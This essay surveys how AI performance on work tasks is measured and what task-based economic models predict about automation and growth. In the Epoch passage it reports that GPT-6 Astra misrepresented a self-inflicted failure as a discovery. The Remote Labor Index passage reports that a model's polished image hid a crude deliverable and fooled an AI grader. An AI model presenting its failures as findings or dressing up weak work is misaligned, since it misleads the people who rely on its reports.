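Because time horizons grow at a fairly steady rate, we can calculate how far a different human baseline would move a crossing point, and the shift is sometimes small. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about the human times. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical engineers, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that would move a crossing point by a little over four months. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which moves a crossing point by two months at most. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

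Familiarity with the work matters more. METR's contractors are skilled, averaging about five years of relevant experience, but they start each task without background, like a new employee, and someone who knows the project would finish sooner. The tasks are also tidier than real work, and METR has found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when it only has to pass an automatic check.

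Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the combined effect by estimating models' horizons at 80% reliability from their ECI scores and comparing them with what OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's current rate of horizon growth, differences of that size amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the benchmarks. If so, the real delay is longer.

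Some of the discrepancy may have other causes. The estimates come from a general index instead of direct measurements, and some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make 80% reliability hard to reach on tasks of any length. Still, another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because being able to do a task and doing it reliably are different standards. The date at which AI reaches human level in the same job would differ by years depending on which standard is used.

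A different baseline moves the crossing point in the opposite direction. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR holds models to a fixed success rate, although people also fail at long tasks. If only 30% of engineers can finish a 20-hour task, a model that finishes it 40% of the time is better than they are, but 20 hours is still beyond its 50% horizon. The alternative is to find the task length at which the model's success rate drops below the human rate.

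That length can become enormous. Suppose the log-odds of success fall steadily with each doubling of task length, for models and people alike, and the model starts two units ahead on one-minute tasks. If its lead shrinks by 0.2 units with each doubling, people overtake it after ten doublings, at about 17 hours. If its lead shrinks by 0.1, they overtake it after 20 doublings, at about two years. If its lead doesn't shrink, they never overtake it. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from a result of this kind, equal to more than 800,000 years. Nobody could test such a number. In practice, it means that the model's success no longer falls noticeably faster than people's over the task lengths METR can measure.

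### Whether the gaps are closing

In abstract puzzles and unfamiliar games, a large human lead disappeared within a few months. Computer use has improved, but its latest scores don't show whether it is still about two years behind programming. Self-driving was falling further behind when METR measured it, and choosing between research proposals hasn't visibly improved. A comparison limited to science, mathematics, coding and puzzles would therefore show AI reaching human level in most fields within a few years of each other. Adding driving or research judgement widens the spread, which grows each year those fields stay behind.

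Researchers' choice of tests biases the comparison towards convergence. METR suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Evaluators also look for tasks that the newest models can't do, which partly offsets this bias, but the next models released can often do them.

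The results also depend on which people AI is compared with. AI is ahead of the average person in scientific knowledge and, on most runs of the four-skill index, in puzzles. It is also ahead of the best specialists in some parts of mathematics, but still behind them in much of AI research.

It isn't yet possible to estimate when AI will reach human level in the fields furthest behind, because successive models all score near chance and there is no trend to extend. Even a one-minute horizon can be extrapolated if it doubles every few months, as METR did for computer use. The *TASTE* results are compatible with research judgement reaching human level in the next release, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, or staying below it long after AI has taken over the calculations.

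## Worker-judged tests across occupations

Mathematics, science questions and software make up a small part of paid work, so progress in them may be a poor guide to how well AI can do the work of nurses, lawyers or office clerks. In the broadest test of other occupations, experienced workers judge whether an AI's output would be acceptable in their own line of work. Mertens and colleagues at MIT published the test's latest results in July 2026, covering 6,648 tasks, 41 language models and more than 60,000 ratings.

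### The MIT survey

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 selected 63% of the 18,786 tasks, those where it estimated that a language model could save a worker at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of each selected task, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do it.

Five models answered each example in no more than 700 words. A US worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. The scale runs from 1 to 9 and reflects how a manager would see the work:

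- 1 to 3: it needs substantial or complete rework.
- 4 to 6: it is useful after editing.
- 7: it meets the minimum requirements as it stands.
- 8: it is as good as an average worker's.
- 9: it is better than an average worker's.

The workers also estimated how long each task would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours. The team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks, repetitive ratings and implausible times.

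Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. These averages understate what the best models could do, because the 41 models date from June 2023 to August 2025 and include small ones.

The table shows results for some of the 22 groups of occupations.

| Occupations | Answers scoring at least 7 | Average task length (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |
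| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Arts, design and media | 57.4% | 14.1 |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |

The repair result covers only the parts of the job that a written answer can handle, so it doesn't mean AI can fix a boiler. Legal work came last, even though language models have passed the bar exam since GPT-4. The legal group has only 600 ratings, or about 120 examples, so its exact figure is uncertain.

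These differences are small compared with those between some benchmarks in other fields, where one time horizon could be a hundred times another. Task length also accounts for some of these differences. Office tasks take about a sixth as long as computing tasks, which would explain roughly five of the eight percentage points between the two groups.

### How much task length matters

Mertens and colleagues describe the relation between length and success with a logistic model:

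log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(T)

T is the time a person would need, in minutes. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The slope, β, is how much the log-odds change when a task becomes ten times as long. For answers scoring at least 7, the team estimates α at 1.02 and β at −0.27. The formula gives a 63% chance of success on a one-hour task, 57% on a ten-hour task and 50% on a 100-hour task.

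In METR's original data on software and research tasks, β is −1.08, so each tenfold increase in task length divides the odds of success by 2.9, compared with 1.3 in the MIT survey. If a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, the MIT slope implies 53% at ten hours and 47% at 100 hours, while METR's implies 34% and 15%. METR's curves for single models are steeper still, with an average slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, or about 2 per tenfold increase, which divides the odds by about seven.

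One possible reason is that METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, which models almost always get right. But when the MIT team removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope hardly changed (from −1.08 to −0.99). Workers' errors in estimating task length would also flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

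The team thinks the kind of task probably matters more. Suppose that a task contains N critical steps, that a single fatal mistake ruins the result, and that

N = N₀ × T^γ

A task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps if γ is 1, but only 1.8 times as many if γ is 0.25. All else equal, a slope a quarter as steep means a γ a quarter as large. Long tasks in the MIT survey would then be long mainly because people read and write slowly, whereas METR's long tasks would consist of long chains of dependent steps.

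The survey's format may also contribute to the shallow slopes. Computing and mathematics has a slope of only −0.29, close to the average for all occupations, even though it is the group most like METR's software tasks. A programmer's 20-hour job may involve running code, finding errors and trying again, but a model in the survey only has to write up to 700 words that look right to a programmer. Mertens and colleagues argue that the length limit would, if anything, hurt long tasks most and make the slope steeper, but their argument doesn't address the survey's omission of work such as running and correcting code.

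### Why a fast doubling time can mean slow progress

The best models succeeded on 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the length of task they could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This doubling time is shorter than METR's current figure of 3.6 months, but how much each doubling raises the success rate depends heavily on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

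At 2.7 months per doubling, feasible task length grows about 22-fold in a year, or 1.34 orders of magnitude. Multiplying by the slope of 0.27 gives a gain of 0.36 in log-odds. Near a 60% success rate, one unit of log-odds corresponds to about 24 percentage points, because the curve's steepness there is 0.6 × 0.4, so the yearly gain is about nine percentage points. With METR's slope, the same doubling time would take a model from 60% to 86% in a year.

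If the curve were almost flat, even a tiny improvement would let a model do far longer tasks at the same success rate. For superior work, for example, task length doubles every 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for minimally sufficient work. The team therefore prefers to measure progress by the change in success rates. The success rate an employer needs also matters. At 80%, the best models never got beyond tasks of about five minutes during the survey period.

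Newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length, with slopes of −0.27 for models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025. But the advantage of models with more than 100 billion parameters was mostly on short tasks, with a slope of −0.32 compared with −0.23 for smaller models. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine shorter ones. If so, bigger pretraining runs alone would improve performance less on long tasks than on short ones, and the even progress of recent years depends partly on post-training.

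### Waves, tides and fast takeoff

The MIT team contrasts two ways that AI could improve at work tasks. In "crashing waves", success falls steeply with task length, so a small improvement takes tasks of a certain length from almost certain failure to almost certain success, while results on much shorter or longer tasks hardly change. Workers whose tasks are affected get little warning. In "rising tides", success varies little with task length, so each improvement raises success a little on nearly all tasks. The team finds little evidence of crashing waves in its data and concludes that rising tides are the main form of progress.

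This contrast leaves out the case that matters most for a fast takeoff. Progress can be abrupt or gradual, and it can affect a few tasks at a time or many together, so there are four cases.

| | A few tasks at a time | Many tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | Crashing waves | Fast takeoff |
| **Gradual** | Piecemeal automation | Rising tides |

People who expect broad pretraining to cause an abrupt transition are predicting very fast gains across many tasks at once, so evidence against "crashing waves" (sudden gains on a few tasks at a time) doesn't count against them. The survey supports their claim about breadth, since newer models improved by similar amounts at every task length and, with a few exceptions, in every group of occupations.

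The survey is evidence against them on speed. For success on 1.5-hour tasks to rise from 60% to 95%, log-odds would have to increase by about 2.5. The best models gained a seventh of that per year, so at the observed pace the rise would take seven years rather than one.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the spread between occupations. Legal and repair work are 0.81 apart in log-odds. If both keep improving by 0.36 a year, legal work will reach any given success rate about 2.2 years after repair work does. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that gap equals about 2.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute, compared with Davidson's best guess of four for the whole economy. A smaller gap is expected because the survey includes only tasks that looked suitable for language models.

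Gradual improvement could still lead to a fairly sudden change in how employers use AI. Suppose employers stop checking AI's work only once it succeeds 95% of the time. On the survey's trend, 1.5-hour tasks would reach that level around mid-2031. The shortest and longest tasks in the survey, from about six minutes to five days, would reach it within 2.6 years of each other. Unchecked automation would be rare for years and then spread through most of this work in two or three years, which is still too slow to be a fast takeoff.

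Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will do most of these tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time, depending on the task's length. The range is 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. Near-perfect success at average quality could take until 2035. They treat these projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow.

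The projections may not be an upper bound. The newest models in the survey came out in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5, and the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen from GPT-5's 150 to 174. METR's time horizons have also kept growing rapidly. Neither measure shows the slowdown the team had in mind, and the projections don't account for AI speeding up AI research.

### What the survey leaves out

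The most important limitation is the choice of tasks. GPT-4 removed more than a third of the O\*NET list before the survey began, including most physical work. GPT-5 then wrote the examples and kept only those that a language model could complete in text with the information provided. A 60% success rate therefore applies only to the selected tasks, which may not include those most likely to hold back the economy.

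Giving the model everything it needs also removes the work of finding information, which is a large part of many jobs. An employee asked to plan next month's shifts usually has to find out who has fallen out with whom, which machine is due for repair and where the old schedule is. The survey also excludes work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

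The workers judged answers by reading them, and nobody put the answers to use. A contract clause can look fine to a lawyer on a first reading and later cause trouble in court. Some good answers may also have received low ratings because a worker would have done the job differently. The 700-word limit may have lowered some scores, although 84% of the answers were under 600 words.

An average of 60% could also describe very different situations. A model might succeed at every task six times out of ten, in which case someone has to check everything it produces. Or it might always succeed at six tasks out of ten and always fail at the other four, in which case an employer could hand over the six immediately. In the survey, one worker rated one answer per model for each example, so the results can't easily distinguish between the two.

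### GDPval and its successors

In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's on tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI employed hundreds of experts to make the tasks realistic, which probably cost millions of dollars. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched the professionals within months of the benchmark's release, and that Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet AI's effects on the economy were still small at the time.

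In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval and two similar tests. They expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful in practice. But because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, they argue that a high score would not mean AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

APEX-Agents, another of the tests they reviewed, is closer to office work. It gives models tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take a professional several hours, and the office software to do them. Mercor, the company that built the test, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first on its *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard with 75.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 68.6%. The margins of error are nearly five points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Still, models have become good at this kind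 of work, including in law, the weakest group in the MIT survey.

Other tests are much harder. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx around 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law, biology and software engineering. In November 2026 the best model scored only 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as bad at software engineering. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also found that models scored below 25% on professional tasks and averaged 2.6% on the hardest ones, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’*.

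Comparing these scores doesn't show which occupations are furthest behind, because designers choose how hard to make each test. They often want low scores, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models. The difference between a score of 12% in one set of fields and 75% in another is due more to the choice of tasks than to the fields.

GDPval selects occupations by their importance to the economy. GDPx rejects this approach because it predicts that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields where very capable models are worth their high cost. It deliberately leaves out government, insurance and real estate. If the prediction is right, a test weighted by economic output would miss the early effects of AI. But whether AI can do nearly all cognitive work depends just as much on the omitted fields, and GDPx can't show whether AI performance in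 them is keeping up.

### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an AI's work on a whole project. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale and the Center for AI Safety collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. Each has the client's instructions, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $630.

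Three trained reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. They agree about 94% of the time. The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best system completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) to this standard. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* had reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (equivalent to 38 projects) for Claude Fable 5.

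Early reports, such as Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Even if the model had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

This is much faster progress than the MIT survey found. The best score rose by 13 percentage points in about nine months, roughly twice the survey's rate. In log-odds it rose by 2 over the same period, about seven times the survey's rate and close to the rate needed to go from 60% to 95% in one year. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could reasonably cite this result.

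Some of the gain came from the test set-up, though. For the July results, the evaluators gave models up to 24 hours per project, a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. They also raised the maximum budget per project from $30 at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. Log-odds also make a rise from a very low starting point look large. The increase is too big to dismiss, but two points in time don't show that success will keep rising at the same rate.

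On the index's projects, models were no less successful when the work took people longer, and if anything slightly more so. Transcribing music or testing a video game can be quick for a professional but beyond current models, yet models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate time horizons for the index. Since the MIT survey also found a fairly flat curve, the steep one in METR's data may be specific to software and similar work. In that case, we can't use a time horizon measured on software to predict when AI will be able to do long projects in other fields.

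Human reviewers were essential because an AI judge overrated newer models. The evaluators had adjusted the judge until its scores matched those of people on earlier models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% where people gave 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 18.8% where people gave 8.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. Tests that rely on AI graders could overstate recent progress in the same way, even if they rank the models correctly.

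### Why whole projects score lower than single tasks

GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects. The table compares the best results on the main tests.

| Test | Work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT survey | Written answers to self-contained tasks | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (late 2025) |
| GDPval | Professional tasks in 44 occupations | Parity with professionals (GPT-5.2) |
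| APEX-Agents | Tasks in banking, law and consulting | 75.5% (2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 15.8% (July 2026) |

One reason is that failures compound in any job that a single mistake can ruin. If a client would accept each of a project's five parts 70% of the time, and the failures were independent, the client would accept the whole project only 17% of the time. If acceptance of each part rose to 90%, the client would accept the whole project 59% of the time. At the MIT survey's pace, that rise would take about 3.7 years, and acceptance of whole projects would increase by about twice as many percentage points as acceptance of their parts.

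This can't be the full explanation, because longer projects presumably have more parts, yet they don't fail more often. The kind of work matters too. Freelance projects often end in a 3D model, a video or a set of matching files, whereas the MIT survey includes only tasks with text output. Among the failures of the models available when the index launched, 46% involved poor quality, 36% incomplete work, 18% damaged or unusable files, and 15% inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. Some projects failed for more than one reason. Newer models produce visibly better work, although none of Fable 5's three published examples was good enough to deliver.

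The evaluators consider using ordinary computer programs among current agents' weakest skills. Architects, animators and sound engineers all need such programs for their work, so agents that used them better could succeed more often in many occupations at once.

Some evidence suggests that this skill can improve quickly. In a study for Epoch AI, Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen found that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). The models play by clicking on the screen. At the hardest setting they win at most 20% of games, compared with about 85% for top human players. But better clicking won't fix an ugly design, and poor quality caused more failures on the index than faulty files did.

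Real jobs also involve finding out what to do. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Six models each got roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help. Graders used lists of requirements based on what Epoch AI expects from its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

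They explain that 65% is a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The figure also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the work, since the requirements it met may have been the easier ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A single mistake like this can make the whole experiment worthless, even if the code and statistics are correct.

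Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) similarly found that most recent models did well on the structured parts of 40 complete data science projects. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart where a human designer produced a simple one, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch AI's style. The test is small and reflects one organisation's standards. It also allows only one attempt, which is harsher than most workplaces, where a manager would comment on a draft and ask for another.

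Epoch AI staff now partly automate basic chart-making, a task Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow as models come to meet all the requirements. Many could follow together if they depend on the same improvement in judgement. That improvement had not arrived by November, when Hong found that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for an employee.

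## Economic models: what lagging tasks do to output

Even if AI became able to do most kinds of work within a year or two, the work it still couldn't do might keep output from rising much. Economists study this with task-based models, in which producing anything requires a set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation means switching a task from people to machines.

### When every task is needed in fixed proportion

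In the strictest version, every unit of output takes a fixed amount of every task. Imagine a firm with 100 workers and ten tasks, with ten workers on each. AI then takes over five of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them. If the firm moves the 50 displaced workers to the other five tasks, each of those now has 20 workers and output doubles. If AI takes over nine tasks, all 100 people can work on the last one and output rises tenfold. In general, if AI takes over a share f of the tasks,

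output relative to before = 1 / (1 − f)

At 99%, output rises a hundredfold.

All of this gain comes from moving workers to the remaining task. If the displaced workers can't do that task, perhaps because bookkeepers can't quickly become electricians, then ten people still do it and the firm produces the same amount as before, even though AI does nine tenths of the work for free.

Under this formula, steady automation also produces very uneven growth. If f rises by ten percentage points a year, output grows by 11% in the first year, 20% in the fifth and 100% in the ninth. In the tenth year, output rises until something outside the model, such as a shortage of materials, limits it. An economy could therefore be most of the way to full automation before its growth became extraordinary.

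If the crossing points follow a bell curve, the late rise lasts longer. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and effective compute growing fivefold a year, going from 90% to 99% of tasks takes a year and a half. In the strict case, output would rise tenfold in that time. Such a transition could still count as slow under Christiano's test. If AI took over all tasks at an even pace over exactly four years, output would double in the first two years and double again in the third, so a doubling within four years would just precede the first doubling within one year.

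### How easily one task can replace another

Real production is more flexible than this. A builder with unlimited free design work but few bricklayers can design houses that need fewer bricks. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another and businesses respond by using about 5% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, businesses don't adjust at all, which is the strict case. At one or above, an unlimited amount of a single task would make output unlimited.

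For elasticities below one, the formula becomes

output relative to before = (1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If they don't move, the exponent is σ / (1 − σ) instead. The table shows how many times its old level output reaches.

| Tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, workers move | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90%, workers move | 10 | 27 | 100 |
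| 99%, workers move | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |
| 50%, workers don't move | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 90%, workers don't move | 1 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99%, workers don't move | 1 | 7.2 | 100 |

Moving workers from automated tasks to the remaining ones multiplies output by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks automated, regardless of the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At 90% automation, this raises output tenfold, about as much as raising the elasticity from near zero to 0.5 would.

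The value of σ is uncertain. Most estimates measure how easily businesses replace labour with capital (machines, buildings and software), which isn't quite the same as replacing one task with another. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3, the mean in a review of many studies. They argue that the estimates for capital and labour are an upper limit on σ for tasks, because a firm that buys more machines can also change which tasks the machines do. This is a good reason to prefer a low value, although every estimate comes from a period in which no large share of tasks became nearly free.

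The table also assumes that AI can do unlimited amounts of the work it takes over. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times as much labour as people already supply, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labour force of 165 million.

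### The bottleneck position

Computers are the main historical reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), notes that a desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, and the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although businesses use vastly more computing power. A model with an elasticity below one predicts this, because people spend a smaller share of their money on something that becomes abundant but can't replace what remains scarce.

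Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. In their model, people and machines don't get better at individual tasks, and automation follows a path set in advance. Growth can stay moderate even when automation is nearly complete, because the tasks not yet automated limit total output. Under the strict formula, if machines take over 2% of the *remaining* tasks every year, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely, however many tasks they already do. Growth can also explode in their model if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the research that produces new ideas.

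Jones and Tonetti model machines that improve over time, and try to measure how much automation has already happened. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each part of the US economy and to estimate how far businesses had automated them over the past century. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the country would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Automating more tasks has therefore mattered much more than improving machines at a fixed set of tasks, which gives some support to people who expect a lot from general AI. However, the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was really half as fast, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage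 points a year to 0.1.

In their simplest calculations, AI does some work with infinite productivity and nothing else changes. Completely automating software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5 and by about 0.9% if it were 0.3. Automating cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3. That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If half the workforce were displaced and moved into the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour there, the same model would give a gain of about 48% with no extra machinery.

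Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with automation producing ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, meaning that the model breaks down, unless some essential tasks always require people. As in the strict case, growth explodes when the last weak links disappear.

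Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in this model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once, whereas real companies would direct research at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no separate category of AI research, so it can't represent AI speeding up its own development. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30%, mainly because the blog's author expects automation sooner.

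These criticisms affect the dates more than the mechanism. Even in the fast scenario, machines gain on people by 9.5 percentage points a year, while the length of the software tasks AI can finish has been growing tenfold a year. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a scenario based on the history of computers could easily be too slow for AI. Faster AI progress would bring the end of the curve forward but wouldn't remove the slow part at the beginning.

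### Jobs whose tasks multiply one another

Bottlenecks also occur within a single job. Economists call production "O-ring" when the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, after the single rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. A machine can take over any of them at a given quality, and the worker then spends the freed time on the rest.

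In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, Imas works through the model assuming that quality is proportional to the time spent. If a machine takes over one of a job's ten tasks and does it exactly as well as the worker did, each of the other nine gets a ninth more time, so output rises by a factor of (10/9)^9, or about 2.6. Even a machine half as good would raise output by 29%. In both cases, automation makes the worker more valuable. The size of the effect depends on the assumption about time, which is generous because spending an hour on a two-minute email doesn't make it 30 times better.

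In this model, gradual progress in AI can lead to sudden changes in how firms use it. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so firms may adopt AI for several tasks at once even when its quality improves smoothly. Imas gives another reason for sudden change. If automating a task costs $10 million, the investment is much more attractive when that task is the last one left to automate in a job, because the firm can then stop paying the worker. A reader commenting on the article concludes that people in such jobs would become more and more valuable until they were suddenly replaced.

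*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for work done in sequence. Because AI can run several adjacent steps as one chain, productivity rises unevenly as AI quality improves. If AI can do steps one to four and six to ten, for example, a person still has to do step five. Once AI can do that step too, it can run the whole sequence alone.

Firms in different industries would still finish automating their jobs at different times, unless the task AI couldn't do was the same in every industry. If AI lacked only one skill that many professions share, such as keeping track of a long project, O-ring jobs would make the change in employment much sharper than the improvement in AI that caused it.

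The gain in output depends on whether people can move to the work that remains. Within a job they often can, because most workers have other tasks to turn to. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) estimates that in only 2% of occupations does a single kind of task take up more than half of a worker's time. In the paper's model of automation by language models, office staff who are good with customers earn more, while those who specialised in processing records move elsewhere and earn less.

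Moving between occupations is harder, although AI may help with that too. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, allow for AI to lower the skill a task requires, opening jobs to people who previously couldn't do them. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28%. When they add the cost of adopting AI, which is highest for less skilled workers, the gain shrinks to 0.3%. These estimates cover wages, not output, but they show how much adoption costs can reduce a projected gain.

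### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year, roughly ten times today's rate. They think there is about an even chance that widespread automation will cause it by the end of the century. One of their arguments allows for permanent bottlenecks. If 10% of tasks stay with people, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30% a year even if that rise took 17 years. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. With 25% of tasks left and an elasticity of one third, output rises only eightfold, and the rise would have to happen within about eight years to count as explosive.

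Their other arguments concern AI that can replace people in general. The number of human workers grows slowly however rich a country becomes, but a growing economy can build more AI workers, which produce more output, which pays for still more AI workers. Ignoring wear and any technological progress, they calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of income that society invests. With s at 20%, the limit is about $15,000. That was also their estimate of what it cost in 2023 to buy as much computation as a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much, the cost is far above the limit, but with hardware prices halving every two and a half years it would come back within range in a little over eight years. If AI also produced new ideas, growth would accelerate instead of settling at a constant rate.

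Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, focus on how difficult the hardest tasks are. They rank tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them and use an elasticity of 0.5. If there are always harder tasks left to automate, and machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year, output grows by about 2% a year, much as it does now. If human abilities have an upper limit, machines reach it and automate every task. In simulations where this takes either 20 years or five, growth eventually settles at 18% a year.

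The rate is the same in both because it doesn't depend on how fast AI took over. Once machines can do everything, long-run growth is

(A − δ − ρ) / η

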